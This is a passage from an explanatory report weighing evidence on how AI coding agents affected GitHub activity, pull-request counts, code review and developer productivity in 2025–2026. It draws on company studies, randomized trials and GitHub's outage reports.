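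Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner than people's depended mainly on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. Lines in the same project don't change independently. One formatting commit altered 128 of Devin's lines, and counting those as 128 separate pieces of evidence makes a result look far more certain than it is. Of 22 analyses that pooled all projects, 15 showed Devin's code changing sooner when the researchers treated lines as independent, but only 3 did when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Comparisons within projects showed no difference, but only 31 projects had both Devin's code and people's, so the method would have missed a gap smaller than about threefold.

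The excess of bug fixes also depends on how commits are classified. The formatting commit has the word "fix" in its title, so a program that sorts commits by keyword counts it as a bug fix. When the researchers applied the approach of Xia and Miller to their own data, agents' code had a lower rate of bug fixes with keyword labels (hazard ratio 0.68) and a higher rate with labels from language models (1.37), but neither result was statistically significant. This doesn't refute Xia and Miller's finding, because they had used a better classifier than simple keywords, one that agreed closely with a hand check of 100 commits. Two studies with different data and methods now suggest that agents' code gets somewhat more fixes, but the size of the effect is uncertain and it may not hold for every agent.

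Studies also seem to disagree on who does the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests, and people opened 27.4%. In Xia and Miller's data, people made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code. The 87.7% figure covers changes of every kind, including new features and tidying up, while the 69.6% figure covers only direct fixes within a month. In the data behind the 87.7% figure, Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge, and Copilot a median of 42 days after. Even in the first week, though, people made most of the changes to agents' code.

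### Pull requests as a measure of useful work

Refused pull requests alone can't account for the growth that Microsoft reported. If its 2.3 million agent pull requests in March 2026 were all those opened, probably well over a million were merged. The number would be 1.4 million at the 61% merge rate among the closed pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, and 2 million at the 87% rate that Barrak and colleagues found for undisclosed agents. Even if the merge rate had fallen from 87% to 61% over Microsoft's ten months, merged pull requests would have grown about 20-fold instead of 28-fold.

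Repairs add little to the total number of pull requests. When an agent makes a mistake and then opens a second pull request to fix it, one finished job counts as two pull requests. About 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests need a verified fix within a month, and agents open most of those fixes, so repairs add roughly 3 pull requests per 100 merged.

The bigger uncertainty is what a merge indicates. In a project with several maintainers, it usually means that someone other than the person who requested the change accepted it, but in a one-person project it may mean only that the owner kept the agent's work, perhaps after a minute. Microsoft counts both equally, and most of these studies cover popular projects, so they can't show how common the second case is across GitHub.

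Most of the evidence also concerns agents that companies have since replaced. The data on merge rates by agent, the 61.4%, the reasons for refusal and the verified fixes all end by July 2025, so they overlap with only the first three of Microsoft's ten months. By the autumn of 2026, Barrak and colleagues were using newer models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to label their data. The pull requests they studied, and those studied by Xia and Miller, run to May 2026, but the main results average over the whole period, so it isn't clear from them whether newer agents do better. The Python sample ends on 20 November 2025, just as the first of the models to which Microsoft attributes the growth were coming out.

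## Studies of agents inside companies

Studies of merged and rejected pull requests mostly cover public projects, because outside researchers can study private code only if a company shares its records. Two large studies from 2026 used such records, one covering Microsoft's own engineers and the other covering several hundred firms that use the same analytics software. Both found roughly a quarter more pull requests after agents came into use. Only the second measured finished work, and it found no clear increase.

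Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, announced in March 2026 that pull requests made entirely by agents were still rare among its 700 or so companies but growing exponentially. Among the companies that used AI most, agents accounted for 8% of pull requests in a Jellyfish snapshot from about that time and 14% in a later one. GitHub's figure for March, which includes agents' drafts that people finished, was 17% across the whole site.

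The two Jellyfish snapshots do not form a consistent series. Between them, the share of companies generating most of their code with AI fell from 64% to 27%, while median AI adoption rose from 63% to 67%. The drop more likely reflects a change in how Jellyfish measured AI-generated code than a real decline of more than half.

### Who used the new agents at Microsoft

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The study dates the rollout to 5 January 2026 and follows the engineers until 29 April. The engineers had already had Copilot in their editors for several years, so the study measures what the new agents added to existing AI tools, not the effect of AI as a whole.

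Claude Code was at first open only to certain divisions and individuals, so the researchers studied adoption of Copilot CLI alone. Colleagues' use was the best predictor of who tried it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216% higher than if none had. If her own manager had used it, the odds were 82% higher. The study can't show whether engineers copied their colleagues or whether similar people work together and like the same tools.

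Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as having kept the tool if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with their first use. Engineers who had been opening two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had opened none, and 31% higher odds of keeping it once they tried it. Heavy users of Copilot in the editor had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool but somewhat lower odds of keeping it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar one. Junior engineers were slightly less likely to try it, and years at the company hardly mattered.

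### How the researchers estimated the 24% increase

Because busy programmers were more likely to take up the agents, simply comparing users with non-users would exaggerate the agents' effect. Murphy-Hill and colleagues instead estimated how many pull requests the users would have merged without the agents:

1. They selected engineers who had used either agent between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout.
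2. They took a sample of similarly active engineers who never used either agent, divided them at random into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day.
3. They fitted a statistical model to the 461 days before the rollout, to learn how the users' output moved with that of the ten groups.
4. They used the ten groups' output over the next 115 days to predict what the users would have merged without agents.

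If everyone at Microsoft merges less during a holiday week, the prediction falls too. The users merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The increase was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. In earlier research on open-source projects, He and colleagues found that the gains from the Cursor editor had disappeared by the third month.

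To test the method, the researchers pretended that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, so they saw no sign that the future users were already pulling ahead that autumn. This test can't detect something that began in January, such as a big project that many of the users were working on.

The choice of non-users may also have inflated the result, because it depends on what people did after the rollout. An engineer who moved to a planning job in February would merge fewer pull requests and have little reason to open a coding agent. She would more likely be in the comparison group, lowering the prediction and making the agents look more effective. The 24% also applies to people who used the tools in the first week, and later or more reluctant users may gain less.

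A second analysis compares each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used one on five or more days. The researchers call this an association because people may use agents most in weeks when they have many easy tasks.

Engineers who used only Copilot CLI had 24.9% more pull requests merged in weeks when they used it than in weeks when they didn't. For engineers who used only Claude Code, the difference was 11.4%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues were surprised, because public comparisons generally favored Claude Code. They suggest that people used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot was better adapted to Microsoft's way of working. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft and that this may have shaped the study and their interpretation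 of it.

The researchers caution that the number of merged pull requests doesn't directly measure the value of the work. Counting merges rewards small, frequent changes and can miss a loss of quality. Some engineers they surveyed said agents let them do jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as splitting up a huge set of tests. If teams were already doing their most important work first, these extra jobs were probably worth less on average than the ones they would have done anyway.

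Murphy-Hill and colleagues included only pull requests on Azure DevOps, another Microsoft service for hosting code, so none of these pull requests count toward GitHub's totals. Their study is separate evidence that professional programmers were using agents in their daily work, but it can't show how much of GitHub's growth came from companies.

### Comparing firms that adopt at different times

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two economists at Harvard, compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They examined whether companies generally benefit from the tools and whether a company as a whole finishes more work, neither of which a study of one company can show. The example below uses invented numbers of pull requests per engineer per month.

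| Firm | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which adopts agents at the start of the second quarter | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| B, which adopts them at the start of the third quarter | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| C, which never adopts them | 15 | 16 | 17 |

Firm A's count rises by 4 when it adopts agents. But the counts at B and C each rise by 1 in the same quarter without agents, so the estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3. When B adopts agents a quarter later, its count rises by 4 while C's rises by 1, which again gives 3. B's engineers opened twice as many pull requests as A's to begin with, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the method compares changes, not levels. The staggered dates also help rule out coincidence, since a single busy season is unlikely to explain jumps at two firms in different quarters.

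Firm A is a poor comparison for B in the third quarter. If A's engineers were still getting better at using agents and its count rose from 14 to 17, comparing B with A would give an estimated effect of 4 − 3 = 1, even though agents had raised B's count by 3. Comparing B with C avoids this problem because C has no agents.

The method assumes that, without agents, all the firms would have changed by about the same amount. Chen and Stratton (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that this is plausible because firms must complete security checks, legal approval and trials before they can use new software. The time this takes varies a lot, for reasons that may have little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

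### More code, but no clear rise in finished work

Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, whose software combines records of coding, tasks, meetings, staff and AI use. Their version of 4 August 2026 covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They updated the paper on 14 November, extending the data to August 2026 and covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, as Woodruff (2026) notes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The August version gives these estimates:

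| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not statistically significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not statistically significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small increase, not statistically significant | Small increase, not statistically significant |

The 23% for agents doesn't confirm Microsoft's 24%, because the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's researchers counted merged pull requests by people who used the agents. Chen and Stratton estimated the effect on a whole firm, including engineers who rarely or never used them. If only half of a firm's engineers used agents and the others' output didn't change, a 23% increase for the firm would mean a 46% increase for each user.

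Chen and Stratton measured finished work using records from task-tracking programs such as Jira. An "issue" in Jira is a single task, such as fixing the leap-year error, and an "epic" is a whole project or feature. A coding issue counts as resolved once the code is in use, so resolved issues are a closer measure of the software customers receive than merged pull requests are.

For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. The true effect could be zero or an increase of several percent, which would still be worth a lot to a large software company. But the number of finished tasks almost certainly grew less than the amount of code.

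Bigger tasks do not appear to explain the result. Chen and Stratton trained software to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. The measure could still miss useful work. For example, a programmer may fix something small without creating an issue for it, or use the time she saves to test her code more thoroughly.

The researchers also found no significant change in employment. For agents, they could rule out falls of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff and more than 13.8% in the number of active engineers. A cut of one engineer in ten could therefore have gone undetected.

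AI assistants don't seem to have moved engineers away from coding. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, analyzed about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms. Before adoption, AI could easily help with 54% of an engineer's tasks, mainly coding that required little knowledge of the company. After adoption, that share rose by one percentage point. The analysis covers Copilot and Cursor but not autonomous agents.

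Jellyfish supplied the data and checked the 2026 paper for confidential information, but not for its scientific content. It sells tools for measuring engineers' productivity, so it has an interest in the subject. The funding came from the payments company Stripe's fellowship on the economics of AI, a Harvard program on inequality and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The firms are all Jellyfish customers, so they may manage their engineers more closely than most companies do. Those in the Jira analysis had also agreed to take part in research.

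### How code review becomes a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished work to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labeled as AI-generated, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, though pull requests stayed the same size. It also describes a junior engineer in the study whose only approver, a senior colleague, had time to look at the work about once a week, so writing code faster would do little for that engineer's output.

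In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can change both how much code engineers write and the quality of that code when it reaches a reviewer. An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. A team has 130 hours a week for review, and before it adopts agents, each pull request needs 1.2 hours.

| Situation | Pull requests opened | Review hours per pull request | Hours needed | Pull requests the team can finish |
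|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 100 |
| More code of the same quality | 123 | 1.2 | 148 | 108 |
| More code that needs more revision | 123 | 1.3 | 160 | 100 |

In the second row, the team opens 23% more pull requests but finishes only 8% more, because it runs out of time to review the rest. In the third, each pull request needs six more minutes of review, and the gain disappears. Unfinished pull requests pile up, so waiting times grow. Nobody is working less, and every engineer may rightly feel that she writes code faster.

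The right remedy depends on whether the problem is too much code or worse code. In both cases the team could spend more hours on review, but in the third row it could also test the agents' work more thoroughly before anyone sees it. Pipeline Mag argues that the main problem is quality, since reviewers requested more changes to pull requests that were no larger. It also raises the possibility that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which would have slowed reviews even if the code was just as good.

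An earlier version of the study gave less cause for concern about quality. Jellyfish wrote of that version, which had data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, that code quality didn't seem to be suffering, although firms weren't shipping significantly more features. In the August version, the review bottleneck appears only with agents. Assistants added little code, and programmers had to accept their suggestions one at a time, which may have left less for reviewers to catch.

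Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose GitHub study found 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity is zero when the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and it is higher when one can more easily replace the other.

A common formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25 is

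output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If AI and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling AI's contribution raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited AI would raise it by no more than 26%. For output to rise further, people would have to contribute more, or AI would have to take over some of the work that now requires people.

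Data from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics, show a more extreme version of the same pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Reviews took 91% longer, and the average pull request was 154% larger. The increases in the number and size of pull requests together imply about five times as much code for 21% more tasks. That gap is so wide that some of it probably comes from differences between the teams rather than from AI.

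### What the choice to adopt can distort

Firms and engineers choose whether to use AI, so adopters may differ from others in ways that affect their output. In March, Jellyfish announced that companies in the top quarter for AI adoption had 100% more pull requests than low adopters, whereas Chen and Stratton, also using Jellyfish data, estimated a 23% effect from agents. Companies in the top quarter also use AI more intensively, which could explain some of the gap, but firms that were already productive may also have been quicker to adopt AI.

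Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences of this kind, but not changes that happen at the same time as adoption. If a firm buys agents in the quarter when it starts building a big new product, its engineers would have written more code anyway, so the estimated effect of agents would be too high. The estimate would be too low if firms bought agents because their projects were falling behind.

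Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show that selection can even reverse a result. They studied 5,425 large firms that used GitHub Enterprise, GitHub's version for large organizations, between January 2021 and June 2025. A simple regression linked adopting Copilot to 1.8% more software engineers. But adopters had been adding engineers before they bought Copilot, so Copilot may not have caused the increase.

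To get around this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms were due to review their GitHub contracts. Firms had set these dates before Copilot launched, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. A firm with an early review was therefore likely to get Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. A review raised the share of firms with Copilot a year later by 19.3 percentage points and lowered technical hiring by about 8%. If the whole decline came from the firms that adopted because of the review, hiring at those firms must have fallen by about 36% (95% interval 3% to 65%). The number of people leaving did not detectably change.

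This approach assumes that contract reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. If a review also led managers to cut the engineering budget, the estimate would be wrong. The estimate also applies only to firms whose decision depended on the date of the review, and most of the data come from before agents were widely used. GitHub supplied the records of contracts and purchases, and Dillon works for Microsoft Research.

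A 36% fall in hiring can be consistent with the lack of a clear employment effect in Chen and Stratton's data. If a firm that normally hires a fifth of its engineers each year cut hiring by 36%, it would have about 7% fewer engineers after a year than it otherwise would. Chen and Stratton's estimate for agents can't rule out a fall of that size.

### How 24% and 28-fold can both be true

Microsoft's report shows a 28-fold increase in agents' pull requests, while the company studies found increases of about a quarter. Most of the gap arises because Microsoft's figure covers only pull requests by agents, while the studies cover all pull requests. The example below, again with invented numbers, shows both kinds of growth at one company.

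| Pull requests in a month | May 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened by agents | 100 | 2,800 | 28 times |
| Opened by people | 9,900 | 9,600 | −3% |
| All | 10,000 | 12,400 | +24% |

Agents' count rose so steeply because it started low and because some of their pull requests replaced ones that people would otherwise have opened. The 28-fold figure measures how quickly programmers handed the job of opening pull requests over to agents, so the 24% figure is closer to a measure of how much more programmers got done.

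The low starting point doesn't explain the growth in GitHub's overall totals, which include people's work. Pushes rose 78%, according to Microsoft's report, and GitHub says merged pull requests rose 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. If the number of users grew by 25%, half of them adopted agents, and those who did produced 24% more, total output would rise by 40% (1.25 × 1.12 = 1.40). Pushes would rise by 78% if users also pushed about 27% more often for the same amount of work, which is plausible given how often agents save their work. But for merges to rise 2.5-fold, users would have to merge almost 80% more pull requests for the same amount of work.

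Smaller changes could explain that, but the company studies show little evidence of them. Chen and Stratton estimate that agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, which implies that the average pull request grew by about 6%. Faros AI found a much larger increase in pull request size. Companies may still differ from the rest of GitHub, where a person working alone can merge every small step as soon as an agent finishes it.

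Automated work and new kinds of users are more likely explanations. An agent can open a pull request for every bug report that comes in, without an engineer starting it each time. Newcomers who build their own apps with AI also add to GitHub's total, but they would not appear in the Microsoft study of professional engineers, which included only people who were already merging pull requests regularly before the rollout.

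The studies also end too early to cover much of the growth. The Microsoft data stop in April 2026, and the data in Chen and Stratton's August version stop in March. GitHub's count of agents' pull requests rose from 17 million in March to 110 million in September. Newer agents may have raised professional engineers' output by more than a quarter since then, but if review is the bottleneck, much of that extra code may not yet have been reviewed.

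## Randomized experiments on programmers' speed

Engineers and firms that choose AI tools may differ from those that don't, and researchers who study company records can only partly correct for this. In a randomized experiment, researchers choose at random who may use the tool. If they use coin tosses to give about half of 1,000 programmers an AI assistant, the two groups should have similar numbers of fast workers, people starting a big project and people who like new software. If one group later gets more done by a margin too large to be luck, the tool is almost certainly the cause. GitHub's totals don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what its users would have uploaded in early 2026 without agents.

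A trial measures the effect of AI only for the people, tools and tasks in it. In a 2023 experiment, programmers with Copilot built a very simple web server 56% faster than those without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that this exercise is unlike most programming and probably resembles code the model was trained on. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task of the kind they do at work. They estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

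### Three company trials of code completion

In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which of their developers would get Copilot first. At the time, Copilot only suggested code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results. Its main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week. The intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

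| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in completed pull requests among users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

Each trial's weight in the combined figure of 26% is 1 divided by its squared standard error, so more precise results count for more. The manufacturer's trial had the most developers but gets only 6% of the weight, because some of its teams received Copilot just six weeks before the others. Microsoft's trial gets 64%, so the combined figure mainly reflects its result.

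Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, because comparing only the people who signed up with everyone else would have brought back the problem of self-selection. They then scaled up the difference to get the effect on users, much as Raymond and Dillon did with the dates of contract reviews. Scaling up the difference also scales up the error, which helps explain why nearly 5,000 developers weren't enough for a precise answer.

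Accenture also abandoned an earlier trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Its data give a rough estimate of a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including this trial lowers the combined increase from 26% to 21%.

Evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, while at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

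It is also unclear whether 26% more pull requests meant 26% more work. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. But commits rose by only about 14%, which would mean 10% fewer commits per pull request, though both estimates are too imprecise to show that pull requests shrank.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how long each task took instead of counting pull requests. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 real bugs and features to work on in large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, then learned from a simulated coin toss whether they could use AI for it. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, splitting the work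 into smaller pieces couldn't make AI look faster.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including any revisions after review, and usually recorded their screens. The researchers then estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

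and adjusted for the forecast difficulty of the tasks. Tasks took 19% *longer* with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. Someone who has worked on a program for five years may be able to fix a bug faster than they can explain it to a model.

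A less noticed result, directly relevant to GitHub's figures, is that developers added 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Since the work took 19% longer, they added roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.24). Anyone measuring lines per hour would have concluded that AI made these developers more productive, although they took longer to finish the same tasks.

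The trial had only 16 developers, and Becker and colleagues caution that AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what similar trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic experiments. In such trials, tasks could take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, and the estimated probability of a slowdown is 66% to 79%.

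### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the estimates in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

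| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If a task took the original developers 100 minutes without AI, the estimated time with AI was 119 minutes in the first trial and 82 in the second. One would expect a change in this direction from better tools, and the change is big. But six of the original developers didn't take part again, and both of the new intervals include zero change.

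Some people on social media nevertheless presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected them by noting that METR considered its own data too compromised to be reliable. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls the trial only very weak evidence of how much more.

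### Why the trials became harder to run

Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the comparison group wanted the tool too. By late 2025, some developers wouldn't join a trial if they had to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The people who declined were often those who expected the most from AI, so METR's trial probably underestimates its effect.

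Of the programmers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold a few tasks from it. For example, a developer might have eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and two that each take 10 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI would cut the total for all ten from 36 hours to 19.2, or by 47%. If she withheld the two long tasks, the trial would record a cut from 16 hours to 15.2, or 5%.

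Some participants also didn't finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

Agents made time harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If a programmer starts three agents and finishes three tasks in an hour, she could report an hour for each task, even though all three took only an hour together. Or she could try to work out how many minutes of attention she gave each task, which is difficult when the tasks overlap.

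There may also be a bias in the other direction. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before these tools existed. If so, a trial in 2026 could find a large benefit partly because the comparison group is out of practice at working without AI. It would correctly measure the effect of taking AI away from these developers, but it would overstate how much faster they are with AI than they were in 2021.

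Programmers who refuse to work without AI aren't necessarily faster with it. Participants in the 2025 trial often kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, and some said working with it took less effort.

### Newer experiments with agents

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) states that earlier productivity studies all tested code completion or chat assistants. This is slightly overstated because Cursor already had an agent mode during METR's first trial, but those agents were far less capable than today's. In November 2026, METR's evaluators reported that models' abilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

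A study can avoid these refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up the same model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold tasks best suited to AI. The researchers also counted only active human time, which reduces the problem of waiting for agents. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it measured the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the gain over working without AI.

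AI may speed up work on actual projects less than it speeds up a fixed task. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a natural experiment from June 2026, when a US export control order left all customers without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. It compares the share of pull requests merged for Fable users and for developers who had never used the model. That share is a limited measure of output, because it stays the same when a developer opens and merges twice as many pull requests.

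Anthropic has run a large randomized trial of a coding agent with social scientists who write code but aren't professional programmers. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that 400 of them were given access to Claude Code, starting in March 2026. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the comparison group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and many people in the comparison group also used AI. For example, 25% of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code. Social scientists who had chosen to adopt agents did produce more research than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

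Surveys are easier to run than trials, but people can badly misjudge their own speed, as the developers who thought they were 20% faster did. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026, their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the gain is so large. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*. They counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and concluded that AI assistants can help but that no simple answer holds in every setting.

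### From time per task to activity on GitHub

A speed trial measures how long a given task takes, while GitHub's totals also depend on which tasks people attempt and how many. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how much the two measures can differ, with the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, split equally between documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour until AI halves the time for a pull request.

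| In an eight-hour day | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 | 4 | None |
| Pull requests | 4 | 8 | +100% |
| Value, if it equals √(documents × pull requests) | 4 | 5.7 | +41% |

The gain in value should lie between 33% and 50%. Her old workload of four documents and four pull requests now takes 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. Her new workload takes 8 hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. The first figure leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI speeds up, and the second includes pull requests that she wouldn't have thought worth an hour each. This assumes that she knows how much time AI saves her and chooses her tasks well.

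The gap widens as AI improves. If a pull request took five hours without AI and one hour with it, she would go from 0.8 a day to 4, a fivefold increase, while the value of her work would rise by 124%. An increase in pull requests can therefore greatly overstate the gain in value, even when every pull request is useful.

METR's 2025 trial gives only limited support to people who think GitHub's growth is empty, or who ask, as The Next Web does, whether the gains from AI coding tools are real or only perceived. The trial ended in June 2025, only a month or so into the ten months over which Microsoft counted a 28-fold rise in agents' pull requests. Its participants were experts on mature projects, where AI had the least to add, so it didn't include beginners, such as an accountant building her first app with Claude. It also doesn't rule out that a developer who is slower on each task gets more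 done by running several agents at once.

The three company trials support those who treat the growth as proof of productivity, but their 26% gain, like the 24% that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found for agents at Microsoft, is far below the growth on GitHub. Merged pull requests rose 2.5-fold. Even with a quarter more users, that is twice as many per user, so speed alone could explain the rise only if the time per pull request had halved. METR's estimate of 18% less time would allow only 22% more tasks in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22), and even the most favorable end of its interval, 38% less time, would allow 61% more. Today's agents may well save more time, but trials of older tools don't measure how much.

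## Strain on GitHub and on open-source maintainers

The work that agents upload uses GitHub's computers, and much of it also takes up maintainers' time, whether or not agents make programmers faster. During 2026, GitHub had repeated outages and added millions of processor cores, while some of the volunteers who run open-source projects restricted who could send them code. These events are a poor measure of how much activity grew, but good evidence that the growth was real and put a strain on both GitHub and maintainers.

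### From ten times the capacity to thirty

In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its current scale. In GitHub's April apology for its outages, its chief technology officer, Fedorov, wrote that work with agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

GitHub's load had grown about 3.5-fold in two years. At that pace, a tenfold increase in capacity would have lasted almost four years. If load instead grew as fast as pushes did in the year to September 2026, when they rose 4.9-fold, a tenfold increase would last 17 months and a thirtyfold one just over two years.

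Fedorov also explained why growth caused trouble in so many places at once. When a programmer opens a pull request for her leap-year fix, GitHub stores the commits, checks whether they conflict with the main version, looks up who may merge them, starts the tests, updates the search index and notifies the maintainer. He listed a dozen systems that a single pull request can touch. A delay in one can spread to others and disrupt the site, even when the rest of the site has capacity to spare. If a database responds slowly, for example, other programs repeat their requests, which adds to its load.

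### What went wrong in April 2026

GitHub's worst week that spring included three problems, and agents' activity doesn't clearly explain any of them.

| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Merging some pull requests undid earlier changes | A software fault that GitHub had introduced |
| 27 April | Pull requests and issues disappeared from parts of the site for about six hours | An overloaded search system, probably after an attack |
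| 28 April | The security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw that could expose every repository | A security flaw, since fixed on GitHub's site |

The fault on 23 April was in the merge queue, a feature that lines up approved pull requests and merges them in order. If the queue combined the calendar's leap-year fix with a new list of holidays, merging the holidays could remove the fix. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. GitHub still had all the commits, but it couldn't safely repair every project automatically, so some customers had to restore their code by hand.

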